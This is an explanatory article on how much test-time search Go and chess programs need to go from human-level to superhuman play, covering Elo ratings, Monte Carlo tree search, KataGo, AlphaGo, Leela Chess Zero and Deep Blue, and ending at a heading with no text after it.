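# How much search does it take to turn human-level AI play into superhuman play?

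## What are Elo ratings and search, and what does a search multiplier measure?

Programs that play Go, chess and similar games usually combine a neural network, trained to judge positions, with a search procedure that uses the network to look ahead. The network can also play on its own. It assigns a probability to every legal move, and the program plays the most probable one. A network used this way is called a raw model, and its play is roughly what a human player would call instinct. Search is the computation a program uses to compare possible continuations before choosing a move.

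KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, illustrates the difference. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a paper on exploiting weaknesses in such programs, estimates that one KataGo network without search has a rating of about 2738, the level of a weak professional. With more than 128 rounds of search per move, the same network plays better than any human. Its training is identical in both cases, so the entire improvement came from using roughly a hundred times more computation per move. Judging whether that amount is typical requires a scale that measures the distance between professional and superhuman play.

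### The Elo scale and its limits

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the usual scale for the United States Chess Federation. Each player has one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the score of a match. If one player leads another by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A lead of 0 gives 50%, a lead of 120 gives 67%, 200 gives 76% and 382 gives 90%. The formula is easier to remember as odds: every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, and every 120 points double them. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes another 416 points, slightly more than the climb from 50% to 90%.

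Because a draw counts as half a win, frequent draws bring the ratings of strong players closer together. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero played 1,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. Although it won far more games than it lost, the draws kept its score to 57%, which the formula converts into a lead of about 52 points.

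Ratings are also meaningful only within the pool of opponents that produced them, because adding 500 points to everybody would leave every prediction unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), a study of the board game Hex, sets it at perfect play, which gives every weaker agent a negative rating. Human ratings come from games between humans, so a program that has played only copies of itself can't be placed on that scale. Even with some shared opponents, the two scales can diverge. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) rates the Go program AlphaGo Zero at 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Those ratings take into account the results of earlier AlphaGo versions against human champions, because without them, according to the paper, the ratings would be "unrealistically high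 due to self-play bias".

Elo ratings also assume transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A should tend to beat C. Rock-paper-scissors violates this assumption completely, and Go violates it in places. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that a Go expert on its team beat KataGo at 100,000 simulations per move by copying a trick discovered by an adversarial program, although top professionals normally cannot beat KataGo at that setting. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that when transitivity fails, the estimated ratings depend on who plays whom. A program could then gain or lose points through the choice of its opponents alone.

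The Elo formula also requires more than a consistent ranking. If A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, A must beat C at odds of 100 to 1. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) discusses how a game can have a clear order of strength and still violate this requirement. This matters for measuring search because large gaps are nearly impossible to measure directly. At a gap of 1,000 points, the weaker side wins only about three games in a thousand, so researchers add up smaller gaps along a chain of opponents, which also adds up the errors in each measurement.

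The errors can reach hundreds of Elo points. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* tries to place a copy of AlphaZero, running 800 simulations per move, on the human Go scale, and its three estimates span 639 points. A chain through the older program Pachi gave 3813, close to the top human rating of the day, 3845. A chain through Pachi with ten times the search gave 3419. A chain through GnuGo, which is weaker than Pachi, gave 3174, around 300th in the world.

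Elo nevertheless predicts results better than its flawed assumptions would suggest. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the statistical model behind it on eight sets of real results and rejected it on all eight. On six of them, including online chess and Go, Elo or one of its close relatives still predicted results better than more elaborate systems that allow for cycles. They explain that most players have few games on record, and a simple model makes fewer mistakes on little data than a flexible one. They also warn that Elo can fail to produce a consistent ranking when the pairings are arbitrary. A gap of one or two hundred points between programs that have played each other is probably sound, but a gap of a thousand points between a program and a human it has never played is a rough estimate.

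### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree one simulation at a time. Each node in the tree is a position and each branch is a move. Go programs usually count simulations as visits or playouts. The *Alphazero Primer* for Lc0, an open-source chess program that uses the same method, describes the simulation loop.

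The program starts at the current position and *selects* a move, then a reply, then a reply to that, until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. It *expands* the tree by adding the legal moves from that position as new branches. It *evaluates* the position by running the network once, which gives a probability for each branch and a value for the position, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. Then it *backs up* the value along the path to the start, updating the average at each position. The value's sign flips at each step because a good position for one player is bad for the other. The program repeats these four steps until its search budget runs out, then plays the move with the most visits.

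Everything depends on the rule for selection. At each position the program follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N_total / (1 + N(a))

P(a) is the move's prior, the probability that the network gives it before any search. N(a) is the number of simulations that have already gone through the move, and Q(a) is the average value from those simulations. In AlphaZero, Q(a) starts at 0, the value of a draw. N_total is the number of visits to the position from which the move is played, and the constant c sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for a move with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as the move is visited and grows slowly while the search visits other moves, so even an implausible move is eventually tried.

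An invented position with three legal moves illustrates the rule. Let c be 1, and let the network's priors be 0.6 for move A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The raw model plays A. Suppose the first visit to A returns +0.2, but the opponent has a strong reply, so every later visit returns −0.4. Visits to B always return +0.1, and visits to C return +0.5. N_total starts at 1 because the network has already evaluated the starting position once.

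| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value backed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.14 | A | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.17 | B | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | B | +0.1 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.22 | A | −0.4 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.24 | B | +0.1 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | B | +0.1 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.28 | C | +0.5 |
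| 9 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.65 | C | +0.5 |

With a budget of two simulations, the program still plays A. With seven, it plays B, which has four visits to A's three. C gets its first visit only in the eighth simulation, but then its score jumps and the search keeps returning to it. After sixteen simulations, A has 3 visits, B has 4 and C has 9, so the program plays C.

Real searches behave much like this. In *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, a Go player who posts online as xela traced the first hundred playouts of the program Leela Zero on a single problem. The network gave one key move a prior of 6%. The move got no visits in the first forty playouts, then 47 of the next sixty. In chess, Silver and colleagues followed AlphaZero's search tree from a hundred simulations to a million in a game against Stockfish. The program considered the move c6 and eventually played d5.

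A simulation usually takes one run of the network, so the number of simulations is a fair measure of computation. It overstates the computation somewhat, because a program can store evaluations and reuse them when the same position recurs. KataGo's developer David Wu, cited in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimates that this typically saves 20% to 50%.

### Two kinds of compute, and the multiplier

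Xela ran the same problem with a later, stronger Leela Zero network. The earlier network took until playout 40 to discard one wrong line, and the later one discarded it by playout 7. That improvement required additional training beforehand.

Training compute is the computation used once, to produce the model. Test-time compute is the computation used on a task after training, which for a game program means the search before each move. AlphaGo Zero's first training run took about three days and 4.9 million games against itself, at 1,600 simulations per move. All of that search counts as training compute because its purpose was to improve the network. After training, each move at the same setting took 1,600 simulations, or about 0.4 seconds. Jones suggests that test-time compute can matter so much, despite being the smaller amount, because search at test time has to find a good move in only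 one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

A search multiplier concerns test-time compute only. It is the factor by which test-time compute must grow to lift a given model, with its training fixed, from one rating to another. If every doubling of test-time compute adds the same number of points, then

search multiplier = 2^(rating gap / Elo per doubling)

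The fraction in the exponent is the number of doublings needed. If the gap is 400 points and each doubling of compute gains 120 points, the model needs 3.33 doublings, or about ten times the compute (2^3.33 ≈ 10). The 120 is a round figure for illustration. It corresponds to a rule of thumb that Jones found in Hex, where an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three, though he fitted that rule to training compute.

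Small errors in either the Elo gap or the gain per doubling can change the multiplier a lot, because both are in the exponent. Halving the gain from 120 to 60 points per doubling squares the multiplier for the same gap, raising it from 10 to about 100. At 120 points per doubling, the 639-point spread in the estimates of AlphaZero's strength corresponds to a factor of 40 in compute.

The formula gives the wrong multiplier when the gain per doubling changes. Suppose the first doubling adds 120 points, the next 100, then 80, 60 and 40. Those five doublings add up to 400 points, so the true multiplier is 32, whereas the formula gave 10 by assuming a constant gain of 120. If the pattern continues, the sixth doubling adds 20 points and the seventh adds nothing. A gap of 450 points then has no multiplier, because no amount of search will close it.

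Jones took agents trained on a 9×9 Hex board and varied the search tree at test time from 1 node to 512. Each agent's rating followed an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flatter at either end. Extrapolating from the steep part therefore underestimates how much search is needed to reach a rating on the upper flat part. It is safer to add up the gains from each doubling over the range in question, and to use the simple formula only where those gains are about equal. Perfect play also sets a limit, because no player can be rated above one that never worsens its position.

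### How far above the best human is superhuman?

A superhuman program is stronger than the best human player, but conventions differ on how much stronger it must be. Under one convention, a program is superhuman as soon as its rating passes the best human's, at which point it would score about 50% against the champion. A stricter convention requires a score of 90%, which corresponds to a lead of 382 Elo points. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* uses the term "strongly superhuman" for a win rate of 90% or more, and rounds the lead up to 400 points.

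At 120 points per doubling, 382 points is 3.2 doublings, so the stricter convention alone multiplies the compute by nine. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) used the looser convention and set the superhuman threshold at 3877, the highest rating any human had held on goratings.org, a site that rates Go professionals. They estimated one of their networks at 3863 with 32,768 visits per move, which they called "just shy of superhuman", and at 3974 with 65,536, a gain of 111 points from one doubling. If that rate held, the network would match the human record at about 36,000 visits, but would need about 390,000, eleven times as many, to score 90% against a player of that strength.

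The looser line has its own weakness, because a program near it can land on either side by chance. When Tseng and colleagues put this network on a public Go server, they split the same 65,536 visits among 64 parallel threads and estimated that version's rating at 3848, below the line again. It won two of three games against strong professionals, a result consistent with a rating on either side of the line. Requiring a 90% score leaves much less room for chance, but that standard is harder to meet in some games than in others. In Go, where draws are rare, it means winning nine games in ten. In chess, a program that never loses must still win eight games in ten, against an opponent who may be content to draw.

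## How much search made Go programs superhuman?

The best-known measurement of what search adds comes from AlphaGo, a series of Go programs from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016, and AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero, which came later that year, learned entirely from games against itself. Silver and colleagues played the four programs against each other at five seconds per move, and added a fifth player, AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which chose its moves without search.

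| Player | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | one network pass per move | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks. The programs have different networks, so their ratings don't measure the effect of hardware alone. AlphaGo Lee used twelve times as many TPUs as AlphaGo Zero but was rated 1,446 points lower. The useful comparison is between the top and bottom rows, which have the same network, so search accounts for the entire 2,130-point difference.

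The raw network would win only about one game in 200,000 against the full program, so the estimate depends on the players rated between them. At least at the top of the table, the ratings agree with a separate match, with two hours per player, in which AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. That score implies a lead of 363 points, close to the 327 in the table.

### From five seconds to points per doubling

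Silver and colleagues give the thinking time for this tournament, five seconds, but not the number of simulations. At AlphaGo Zero's training speed of 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, five seconds would allow 20,000. Its successor AlphaZero ran about 16,000 simulations per second, according to figures collected in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which would allow 80,000. From a single network evaluation, it takes 14.3 doublings to reach 20,000 simulations and 16.3 to reach 80,000. The average gain per doubling is therefore 149 Elo points with the lower estimate and 131 with the higher one, so a fourfold uncertainty about the amount of search has little effect on it.

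The average is still a poor guide to the search multiplier, because it is calculated from the two ends of a curve and doesn't show the shape in between. Schmid and colleagues (2021), whose ratings the KataGo researchers reproduce, tested AlphaZero at Go with 800 and with 16,000 simulations per move. The larger search was 1,040 points stronger, a gain of 241 per doubling. If AlphaGo Zero gained at that rate above 800 simulations, its search up to 800 would have added only about 105 points per doubling. Most of the 2,130 points also probably lie above the level of the best human player, so they don't show how much search it took to catch up with humans.

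### Where the best humans stand on AlphaGo's scale

Estimates of the best human players' ratings differ by about 600 points. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, puts them in the low 3,000s. Kenneth Regan's *Truth From Zero?* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 "over 1,500 points higher" than the best humans' ratings, which implies that theirs are below 3,685.

If the best human is rated 3,100, AlphaGo Zero's raw network is only 45 points short, and at 149 points per doubling of compute it needs 1.2 times its compute to match that player. If the best human is rated 3,685, the network is 630 points short and needs 19 times its compute. Requiring a 90% score instead of a match raises the two multipliers to 7 and 110. In both cases, the choice of human rating changes the answer by a factor of 15, far more than the uncertainty about how many simulations fit into five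 seconds.

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol provides a check. The score implies a lead of about 240 Elo points, which would put Lee near 3,500. But five games are so few that, at 95% confidence, the score is compatible with any rating for Lee from about 2,800 to 3,900.

The match against Fan Hui is better evidence about the low estimate. Fan was a 2-dan professional, far from the top of the world rankings, and he lost to a program with a rating of 3,144. In 2022 the top European professional had 2,979 points on goratings.org, while the world's number one had 3,845. A rating in the low 3,000s is therefore about right for a good professional but probably several hundred points too low for a world champion.

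Regan's figure also has a weakness, because it compares AlphaGo's rating with human ratings from a different list. The KataGo researchers consider AlphaGo's scale and the goratings.org scale broadly similar because both are anchored to human players, but not directly comparable. A rating of 3,500 to 3,700 for the best human on AlphaGo's scale fits both Regan's figure and the match against Lee. With that range, AlphaGo Zero's search multiplier is roughly 8 to 20 for equality with the best human and 50 to 120 for a 90% score, if the average gain per doubling applied from the start.

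### Two estimates of KataGo without search

KataGo allows a more direct estimate because anyone can run it with any number of visits. To make that estimate, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* first ranks KataGo's raw network against human players in two ways.

One estimate of the raw network's strength comes from KGS, an online Go server where people run KataGo without search as a bot. Comparing the bots' ranks with those of human players who also have official European rankings suggests that the raw network is about as strong as a top-100 European player. KGS ranks are only a rough guide and tend to be slightly higher than European ones.

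The other way was a chain of program results, ending at ELF OpenGo, a Go program from Facebook:

1. ELF OpenGo, with 80,000 visits per move, won all 20 games against four professionals ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. The researchers assumed that it would score at least 90% against the best human, who had 3,845 points, and so gave it 4,245. A later ELF network was about 150 points stronger, which makes 4,395.
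2. The best network from the original KataGo paper of 2019 was about as strong as that later ELF network, so it also received 4,395 at 80,000 visits.
3. Cutting this network's search from 80,000 visits to 1,600 costs it about 834 points, by extrapolation from its results at lower settings.
4. The newer KataGo network, without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against the older one at 1,600 visits. That puts it about 823 points lower.

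Subtracting 834 and 823 from 4,395 leaves 2,738. The Elo formula gives 828 for the 3,200 games, almost the same as the researchers' figure.

The assumption about ELF OpenGo is the weakest part of the estimate. As the researchers acknowledge, a 20–0 record shows with 95% confidence only that the win rate is at least 83%, which is a lead of 277 points, not 400. Even that lead is over four players in the top 30, none of them ranked first. On the other hand, 4,395 is meant as a minimum. AlphaGo Zero's raw network had 3,055 points on its own scale, and the researchers expect KataGo's network to be, if anything, stronger. An error of 300 points in either direction wouldn't be surprising.

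Still, the paper's description of the raw network as a weak professional is more plausible than its remark elsewhere that the network is "competitive with top professionals". At 2,738 points, the network would beat the world's number one less than once in 500 games.

### How many visits KataGo needs

The researchers started with the raw network's rating and added the gains from search, which they measured in games among KataGo networks. Tseng and colleagues also started from 2,738, and their results imply another rating at 4,096 visits.

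| Visits per move | Estimated rating | Elo per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw network) | 2,738 | – |
| 8 | 3,063 | 108 |
| 512 | 4,500 | 240 |
| 4,096 | 5,124 | 208 |

With 8 visits, KataGo ranks among the top 500 players in the world, and with 512 it is rated 655 points above the best human. A straight line between those two settings, with visits on a logarithmic scale, reaches the best human's rating of 3,845 at about 77 visits. The researchers use a more cautious threshold of 128 visits for superhuman play. By the same interpolation, KataGo would be rated about 4,020 at that setting, enough to score 73% against the best human. A score of 90% would take about 230 visits.

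This network therefore needs a search multiplier of about 80 to equal the best human and 230 to be clearly stronger. At AlphaGo Zero's average of 149 points per doubling, equality would have required a multiplier of 170. The researchers describe the gain per doubling as roughly constant. Their numbers fit that description above eight visits, but the first three doublings bring less than half as much as the next six. With so few simulations, the program can examine little beyond the moves its network already prefers.

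### Points against programs and points against people

KataGo's gains were measured in games between programs and may be smaller against humans. Pachi's results suggest how large the difference can be. In the ratings from Schmid and colleagues, increasing Pachi's playouts from 10,000 to 100,000 raised its rating by 638 points, or 192 per doubling.

Pachi's results on KGS are far more modest. Its developers report a rank of 2-dan on a six-core desktop processor and 3-dan to 4-dan on a cluster of 64 machines. The KataGo researchers estimate that the cluster ran about 200 times as many playouts as the desktop. By the European Go Federation's formula, the step from 2-dan to 4-dan is worth about 244 Elo points, or at most 32 per doubling of search. Part of the shortfall comes from the cluster, since playouts help less when they are split across many machines.

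The same discrepancy explains why the estimates of AlphaZero's strength through Pachi, 3,813 and 3,419, differ by 394 points. Based on Pachi's human ranks, the researchers credited it with at most 244 points for ten times the search, while the program ratings imply 638, which is 394 more.

If the gaps on KataGo's curve are also twice as large as they would be against humans, the effect depends on which end of the chain is correct. If ELF OpenGo's rating of 4,395 is correct, the raw KataGo network rises to about 3,570 and needs only 16 visits to match the best human. If the raw network's rating of 2,738 is correct, it needs about 2,300 visits. The KGS comparison supports the lower rating for the raw network, so if the curve is inflated, the true number of visits is more likely to be above 77 than below it.

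Other networks need very different amounts of search. AlphaZero's three estimated ratings at 800 simulations range from 3,174 to 3,813. If each doubling of simulations adds 241 points, it would reach 3,845 at between about 880 and 5,500 simulations.

A fourth estimate, based on AlphaGo Lee's match in Seoul, puts AlphaZero at 800 simulations 31 points above Lee Sedol. This is probably too high. AlphaGo Lee won the match with two hours for each player, but the calculation gives it the same lead over Lee when it thinks for one second per move. A program is much weaker with that much less time, and there is no reason to think a human loses exactly as much strength.

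Tseng and colleagues found an even wider spread between two networks measured on the same rating scale. A KataGo network with some additional training reached 3,951 points with 64 visits, above the highest human rating on record. A vision transformer, a design that comes from image recognition, needs about 36,000 visits to match that record with the same kind of search, which is over 500 times as many. The multiplier of 80 therefore describes one well-trained network and doesn't apply to Go programs in general.

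### An opponent that beats KataGo at every search level

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is 1,279 Elo points above the best human, who should win about one game in 1,600. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. Using 600 visits per move, the program won almost every game against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although amateur Go players could beat the program themselves.

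| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none (raw network) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and are 125 times as many as ELF OpenGo used against professionals. More search helps KataGo against this opponent, but slowly. The opponent's lead falls from 623 Elo points at 4,096 visits to 164 at ten million, so KataGo gains 41 points each time its visits double. Against ordinary opponents it gains about five times as much. If this slower rate continued, KataGo would need around 160 million visits per move to break even. Fifty games are too few to measure the rate precisely, and the true win rates at one million and ten million visits could easily be the same.

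A likely reason is that search relies on the network's own evaluations. In the games it loses, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the problem only one move before the decisive loss. Averaging evaluations across positions removes errors that vary between them, but an error shared by all of them remains until the search reaches positions where the outcome is plain. Search corrects other weaknesses much more easily. An earlier opponent from the same team won all 160 games against the raw network but could no longer exploit KataGo once KataGo had 32 visits.

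Judged only by its games against KataGo, the opponent would be rated nearly 5,750, yet it loses to amateurs, so no single rating can predict both results. KataGo's own rating predicts only how it would do against strong players who play their normal game. In that sense "superhuman at about 80 visits" is a fair description, but a superhuman rating doesn't mean that no human can win. The Go expert who copied the opponent's trick beat a KataGo bot even after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose. KataGo has no known search multiplier against opponents of this kind, because it still lost most of its games at the largest search budget tested.

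Other programs share the weakness, though less severely. The opponent, which had not trained against either program, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat either program.

Further training protected KataGo better than search did, at least for a time. In December 2022, its developers began including the relevant positions in a small share of its training games. By May 2023, a new network using only 32 visits won all 50 games against the original opponent. After more training of its own, that opponent won 47% of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

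## How much search does a chess program need to pass the best humans?

Chess offers a better-documented starting point than Go because several groups have tried to make a chess network as strong as possible without search. The best-known attempt is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that Google DeepMind trained to imitate the chess engine Stockfish. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) downloaded 10 million games from the chess website Lichess. They ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position to estimate the move's winning chances. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single processor about 24 years. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates from the position and the move alone.

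During play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about thirty times in a typical position, and picks the move with the best predicted chances. Strictly speaking, thirty passes are too many for a raw model, but the program never looks ahead to the opponent's replies. Stockfish did the looking ahead when it produced the training data.

In blitz games on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2,895 against humans but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs, which included three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0). One version chose the move to which the network gave the highest probability (its "policy"), one chose by the network's value estimate alone, and one searched with 400 simulations.

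| Program | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| DeepMind transformer, 270M parameters | – | 2,299 | – |

Going from one evaluation to 400 simulations takes 8.6 doublings. AlphaZero gained 693 points, or 80 per doubling, and Leela gained 566, or 65 per doubling. Leela gained less against the programs on Lichess, where its rating rose from 2,224 to 2,620, or 46 points per doubling. Pachi's gain in Go also shrank when its opponents changed.

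The middle column shows that the gain from computation depends on how it is used. A player that uses only values evaluates the position after each legal move, which takes about thirty evaluations, or nearly five doublings. This gained AlphaZero 215 points and Leela 126. Going from there to 400 simulations of tree search, another 3.7 doublings, added 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. The value player uses most of its evaluations on moves that no strong player would consider, and tree search largely avoids those moves. Stockfish also plays better when it can divide its time freely among the moves. In the tournament, it had a rating of 2,711 with 50 milliseconds for each legal move separately, and 2,935 with 1.5 seconds for the position as a whole, which is about the same total time.

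### Why a blitz rating of 2,895 isn't world-champion strength

The figure of 2,895 is on a different scale from Magnus Carlsen's record classical rating of 2,882, which FIDE, the International Chess Federation, calculated from over-the-board games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength.

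The two ratings also measure play at very different speeds. In blitz, each player has a few minutes for the whole game, while a classical game can last several hours. Humans play much better with the extra time, but a network without search plays the same move either way.

Even on Lichess, the transformer's two ratings are 596 points apart. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on. The transformer is bad at finishing won games, because it rates several winning moves as equally good and may wander between plans.
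- Most humans on Lichess rarely play against programs, so the two groups' ratings may be poorly aligned.
- A chess master who studied the games found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than humans do.

Stockfish also helped the transformer with the first problem. When the transformer gave all of its top five moves a winning chance above 99%, Stockfish checked those estimates and, if it confirmed them, chose one of the five moves.

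The blitz result is still informative. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a LessWrong forum post, challenged the claim of grandmaster-level play, but its author later added that unpublished results from the researchers supported the claim. A commenter who often plays on Lichess put most grandmasters at 2,600 to 2,800 in blitz there. By that standard, the network plays blitz like a strong grandmaster. It is unknown how it would do against the same people with two hours on the clock.

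### Raw networks in 2026

Leela's networks have since overtaken DeepMind's. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a 191-million-parameter network that learned from games in which an earlier Leela network searched 600 positions per move. Choosing each move in a single pass, the new network scored 2,374 points on a scale anchored to the DeepMind transformer's 2,299. It used 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with the transformer's 427 billion. An older Leela network of about the same size scored 2,096. At 65 points per doubling of compute, the older network would need about 19 times its compute to match the new one.

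Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the 191-million-parameter network further by having it play against itself without search. Their best version gained about 17 points, give or take 8. They also trained a version only on tactical puzzles. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. This is a reason to be careful with puzzle scores, which are often used as evidence of strength. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), for instance, used puzzles to argue that Leela's latest network had overtaken DeepMind's.

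No raw network is known to match the world champion at classical time controls, and according to Miłosz and colleagues, nobody has tested one under those conditions. The only games against humans they found outside Lichess blitz are five reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), where the same Leela network won all five against a player rated above 2,100. At 95% confidence, five wins are compatible with a true win rate as low as 48%, so they don't show that the network is the stronger player.

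A chess network can do something like calculation even when it plays without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that a Leela network represents good future moves internally, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on them. They put Leela's policy at perhaps 2,400 on the FIDE scale, but call this "tricky to estimate".

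If that guess is right, the network is 482 points below Carlsen's record. To match him, it would need about 170 times its compute if each doubling adds 65 points, or about 1,400 times if each adds 46, the rate from the Lichess games. An error of 100 points in the guess would change the first figure by a factor of about three and the second by more than four. A 90% score requires another 382 points, which raises even the lower figure to about 10,000. Ruoss and colleagues measured the gain only up to 400 simulations, so the rate may not hold that far.

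With full search, the programs play much better than humans. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, from a list that rates programs by their games against each other.

### A small network with a lot of search

Louay Alsakka, an independent developer, took the opposite approach, using a weak network and much more search. In *Efficient Thinking* (2026), he trained a network of only 3.45 million parameters on positions that Stockfish had evaluated, then froze it and increased the number of Monte Carlo simulations per move.

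| Simulations per move | Rating | Elo per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| none (raw network) | 2,448 | – |
| 800 | 2,734 ± 76 | 30 |
| 1,600 | 2,780 ± 82 | 46 |
| 3,200 | 2,839 ± 76 | 59 |
| 6,400 | 2,903 ± 82 | 64 |
| 12,800 | 2,967 ± 115 | 64 |

Alsakka calls the first 286 points "huge and cheap". They take little time, but reaching 800 simulations requires 9.6 doublings, so each doubling adds only about 30 points on average, compared with 58 for each of the four doublings above 800. The curve shows no sign of flattening, but it isn't precise enough to show its exact shape. If the errors at its two ends are independent, the average gain per doubling above 800 simulations could be anywhere from about 24 to 93 points.

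The slow start may also come from the way Alsakka measured strength. He rated his program against Stockfish, using a setting that weakens the engine to a chosen rating. Against an earlier set of opponents, the raw network was rated about 2,150 and the version with 800 simulations 2,749. By those figures, the search added about 600 points instead of 286, an average of 62 per doubling. He writes that the older figures are within 100 points of the newer ones, but the two ratings for the raw network differ by almost 300.

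The version with 3,200 simulations was 105 points ahead of the version with 800 on the rating ladder, but 260 points ahead when the two played each other.

Such a ladder can hide large differences in strength, as one of Alsakka's own findings shows. A modified search that narrowed its choice of moves in stages seemed to play as well as ordinary search while running 4.8 times faster. But when he ran thousands of games between the two, the modified version was about 200 points weaker with equal simulations and about level with equal time.

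The ladder also provides little evidence about strength against humans. Stockfish had only 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per move, so it played below its nominal rating, and Alsakka warns that his figures aren't calibrated to over-the-board chess. At face value, they put the program level with Carlsen's rating of 2,882 at about 5,000 simulations. Alsakka allows for an error of 100 points, which widens the estimate to between 1,600 and 15,000. That is more search than the estimate for Leela's much larger network at 65 points per doubling, as expected from a weaker evaluator, but the two estimates use rating scales that nobody has calibrated against each other.

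Alsakka self-published the work on TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers. In reply to a criticism, he said he ran the experiments himself but relied heavily on an AI model to edit and write the paper. The code and the network are public, so others could repeat the measurements, but there is no sign yet that anyone has.

### Deep Blue and the desktop programs of 1997

Computers first beat the best humans with evaluators far weaker than any of these networks. Older chess programs evaluated enormous numbers of positions with a hand-written formula that counted material and scored features such as king safety. *Leela vs Stockfish* (Jon Mike, 2019) compared the two approaches by letting Leela evaluate one position per move and limiting Stockfish 10, which still used a hand-written formula, to 750. Leela scored 91.5% over 53 games, a lead of 413 Elo points, so its better evaluation more than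 made up for Stockfish's larger search.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, made up for crude evaluation with speed. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Its 480 custom chips examined 100 to 200 million positions per second, depending on the position. At three minutes per move, that is 18 to 36 billion positions, whereas a modern network seems to need a few hundred or a few thousand evaluations.

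A good desktop program of the time examined perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 positions per second, so Deep Blue was roughly a thousand times faster. Rough estimates put the desktop programs at 2,400 to 2,500 points, 300 to 400 below Kasparov's rating of about 2,800. If each doubling of search was worth 50 to 70 points, a common rule of thumb for such engines, closing that gap would have taken 20 to 250 times as much search. A desktop program would have needed 1 to 13 hours per move instead of three minutes.

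By the same rule, a thousandfold speed advantage should have added 500 to 700 points, putting Deep Blue at least 100 points above Kasparov. Deep Blue won the match by only one game, but six games are too few to contradict the rule. The gain was probably smaller than 500 points anyway, because Deep Blue split its search across hundreds of chips, which made the search less efficient, as it did on Pachi's cluster.

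A desktop computer given a long time to search would also have run short of memory. A typical home computer of the time had perhaps 16 megabytes for storing positions already searched, and once that was full, the program would have repeated more and more of its work. Both problems suggest that the true multiplier was closer to 250 than to 20, and possibly higher.

### How much time does the human get?

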